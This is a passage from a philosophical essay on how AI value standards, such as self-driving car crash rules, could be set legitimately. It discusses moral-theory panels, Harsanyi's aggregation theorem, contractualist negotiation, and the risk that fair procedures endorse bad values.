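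The choice of moral theories can determine the result. Kantianism, utilitarianism and Rawls's contractualism all come from European and American philosophy. A panel in Seoul might add Confucian ethics, with its emphasis on respect for elders, and find less support for sparing the young. Counting theories is also somewhat arbitrary, since a panel that listed two versions of utilitarianism separately would give utilitarianism twice the influence.

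AI might do some of this work. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) treats human preferences as evidence about how AI should behave, not as the final standard, and suggests that language models could help with reflective equilibrium by comparing principles, producing counterexamples and pointing out inconsistent judgments. But Neuman warns that they may also produce polished compromises that hide disagreement. A company would also have a conflict of interest if its model helped choose the standards for its own products.

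Whoever does the screening will sometimes be wrong, so people need a way to challenge the result. Abiri recommends making the rules for AI in institutions a society already recognizes, explaining them in terms its people find credible, and guaranteeing impartial review. For self-driving cars, a transport ministry could publish the crash rule with its reasons, and a victim's family could ask an independent body to review both the decision and the rule.

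### Different results in different countries

Two countries could follow CREP and reach different results. Suppose Colombia and Japan both use it to decide between two elderly pedestrians and one child. Both would reject gender as a consideration. Moral theories disagree about age, so public opinion would have more influence on whether age should count. Colombia might decide to spare the child, while Japan might spare the two elderly people.

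Both decisions could be legitimate if each public took part and each government gave reasons that its critics could examine. Accepting this doesn't require moral relativism, because someone who believes the question has one right answer can think Colombia got it wrong and still accept that Colombia was entitled to decide. A foreign carmaker that disagreed with Colombia's decision could argue for a different rule or decline to sell cars there, but it would have no right to install its own rule secretly.

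The result would look like local matching on some questions, but neither country could use CREP to justify sparing women before men unless its panel found a serious theory that supported the preference.

### Standards negotiated by the people affected

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, would have people negotiate standards for AI instead of adding up their preferences. The best-known argument for adding them up comes from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that every person's preferences, and the AI's, satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, that everyone has the same beliefs about the facts, and that the AI prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Then the AI's preferences must be a weighted sum of people's preferences:

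U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Here Uᵢ(x) is how good outcome x is for person i, and wᵢ is the weight that person gets. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued for equal weights, but these mean little without a common scale for comparing one person's gain with another's loss. Whoever sets that scale decides how much each person's wishes count, and the formula doesn't settle who should have that authority.

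Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a contractualist proposal in which the people affected by each kind of AI system would agree on standards for its role. Self-driving cars and personal assistants would have different standards. The negotiators wouldn't have to agree on how to rank every outcome. For example, cyclists, drivers and carmakers could agree on a minimum passing distance even if they disagreed about why it mattered.

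One theory of what makes such an agreement fair is that everyone must gain compared with a fair starting point. Another, associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, is that the standards must be ones nobody could reasonably reject. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues lean towards the second, and add that systems which exercise power over people need standards that are legitimate as well as fair.

If people can't agree, the paper suggests that each group could run its own system, as long as the system does little harm to outsiders. This would work for many chatbots but not for self-driving cars, which can kill people outside the group. Developers could also work out what people would agree to if they negotiated. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) develops this idea, proposing that AI systems use less demanding approximations of an ideal agreement when time and computing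 power are limited.

An imagined agreement has much less authority than a real one. An 80-year-old who objects to a crash rule can say so in a negotiation, but if a developer predicts what she would accept and she never hears about the prediction, she can't correct it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognize that standards "we" would endorse require a group that can endorse them, and call for new democratic bodies and more public participation in designing AI.

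### When a fair procedure endorses bad values

Kazeev and Phan share the objection to matching preferences, but argue that negotiators with bad values may write those values into the agreement. They point out that a legitimate process can still produce bad norms. One of their examples of a harmful popular view is support for physically punishing children. They cite an estimate that about 30 percent of adults worldwide think such punishment is necessary to raise a child properly, and in some countries most adults do. If parents in one of those countries negotiated standards for a parenting chatbot, they might agree that it should recommend hitting children.

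A contractualist can answer that children are affected too and could reasonably reject this standard. I think this answer succeeds, but it shows that the procedure depends on prior moral judgments. Somebody has to speak for the children and decide which objections are reasonable, and many of the parents would dispute those decisions. Steingrüber and Baum argue more generally that every democratic procedure relies on norms, such as equal votes or open discussion, that some of the people affected may reject, so the procedure can't fully justify itself. They also worry that the norms everyone could accept would be too minimal to regulate an AI.

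Kazeev and Phan would not let any local majority override their floor of accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness. But someone also has to decide what the floor contains. They accept that their defense of it comes from a particular tradition, and want developers to publish each version with its reasons so that affected communities, researchers and regulators can challenge it. That is better than a hidden default, but it gives these groups less power than they would have if they could change the floor themselves. Kazeev and Phan also think that existing benchmarks, audits and safety institutes are enough to govern the floor, but Colombians have no more control over most of these than over the engineers in California.

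Steingrüber and Baum suggest that experts and the public could share the work. For example, the public might propose reasons for a machine to consider, and experts might add to these or veto some. For a crash rule, experts could exclude gender and status, and a citizens' assembly could decide how much weight to give age and the number of people. The experts would need a mandate for their veto, which an elected legislature could grant and later withdraw.
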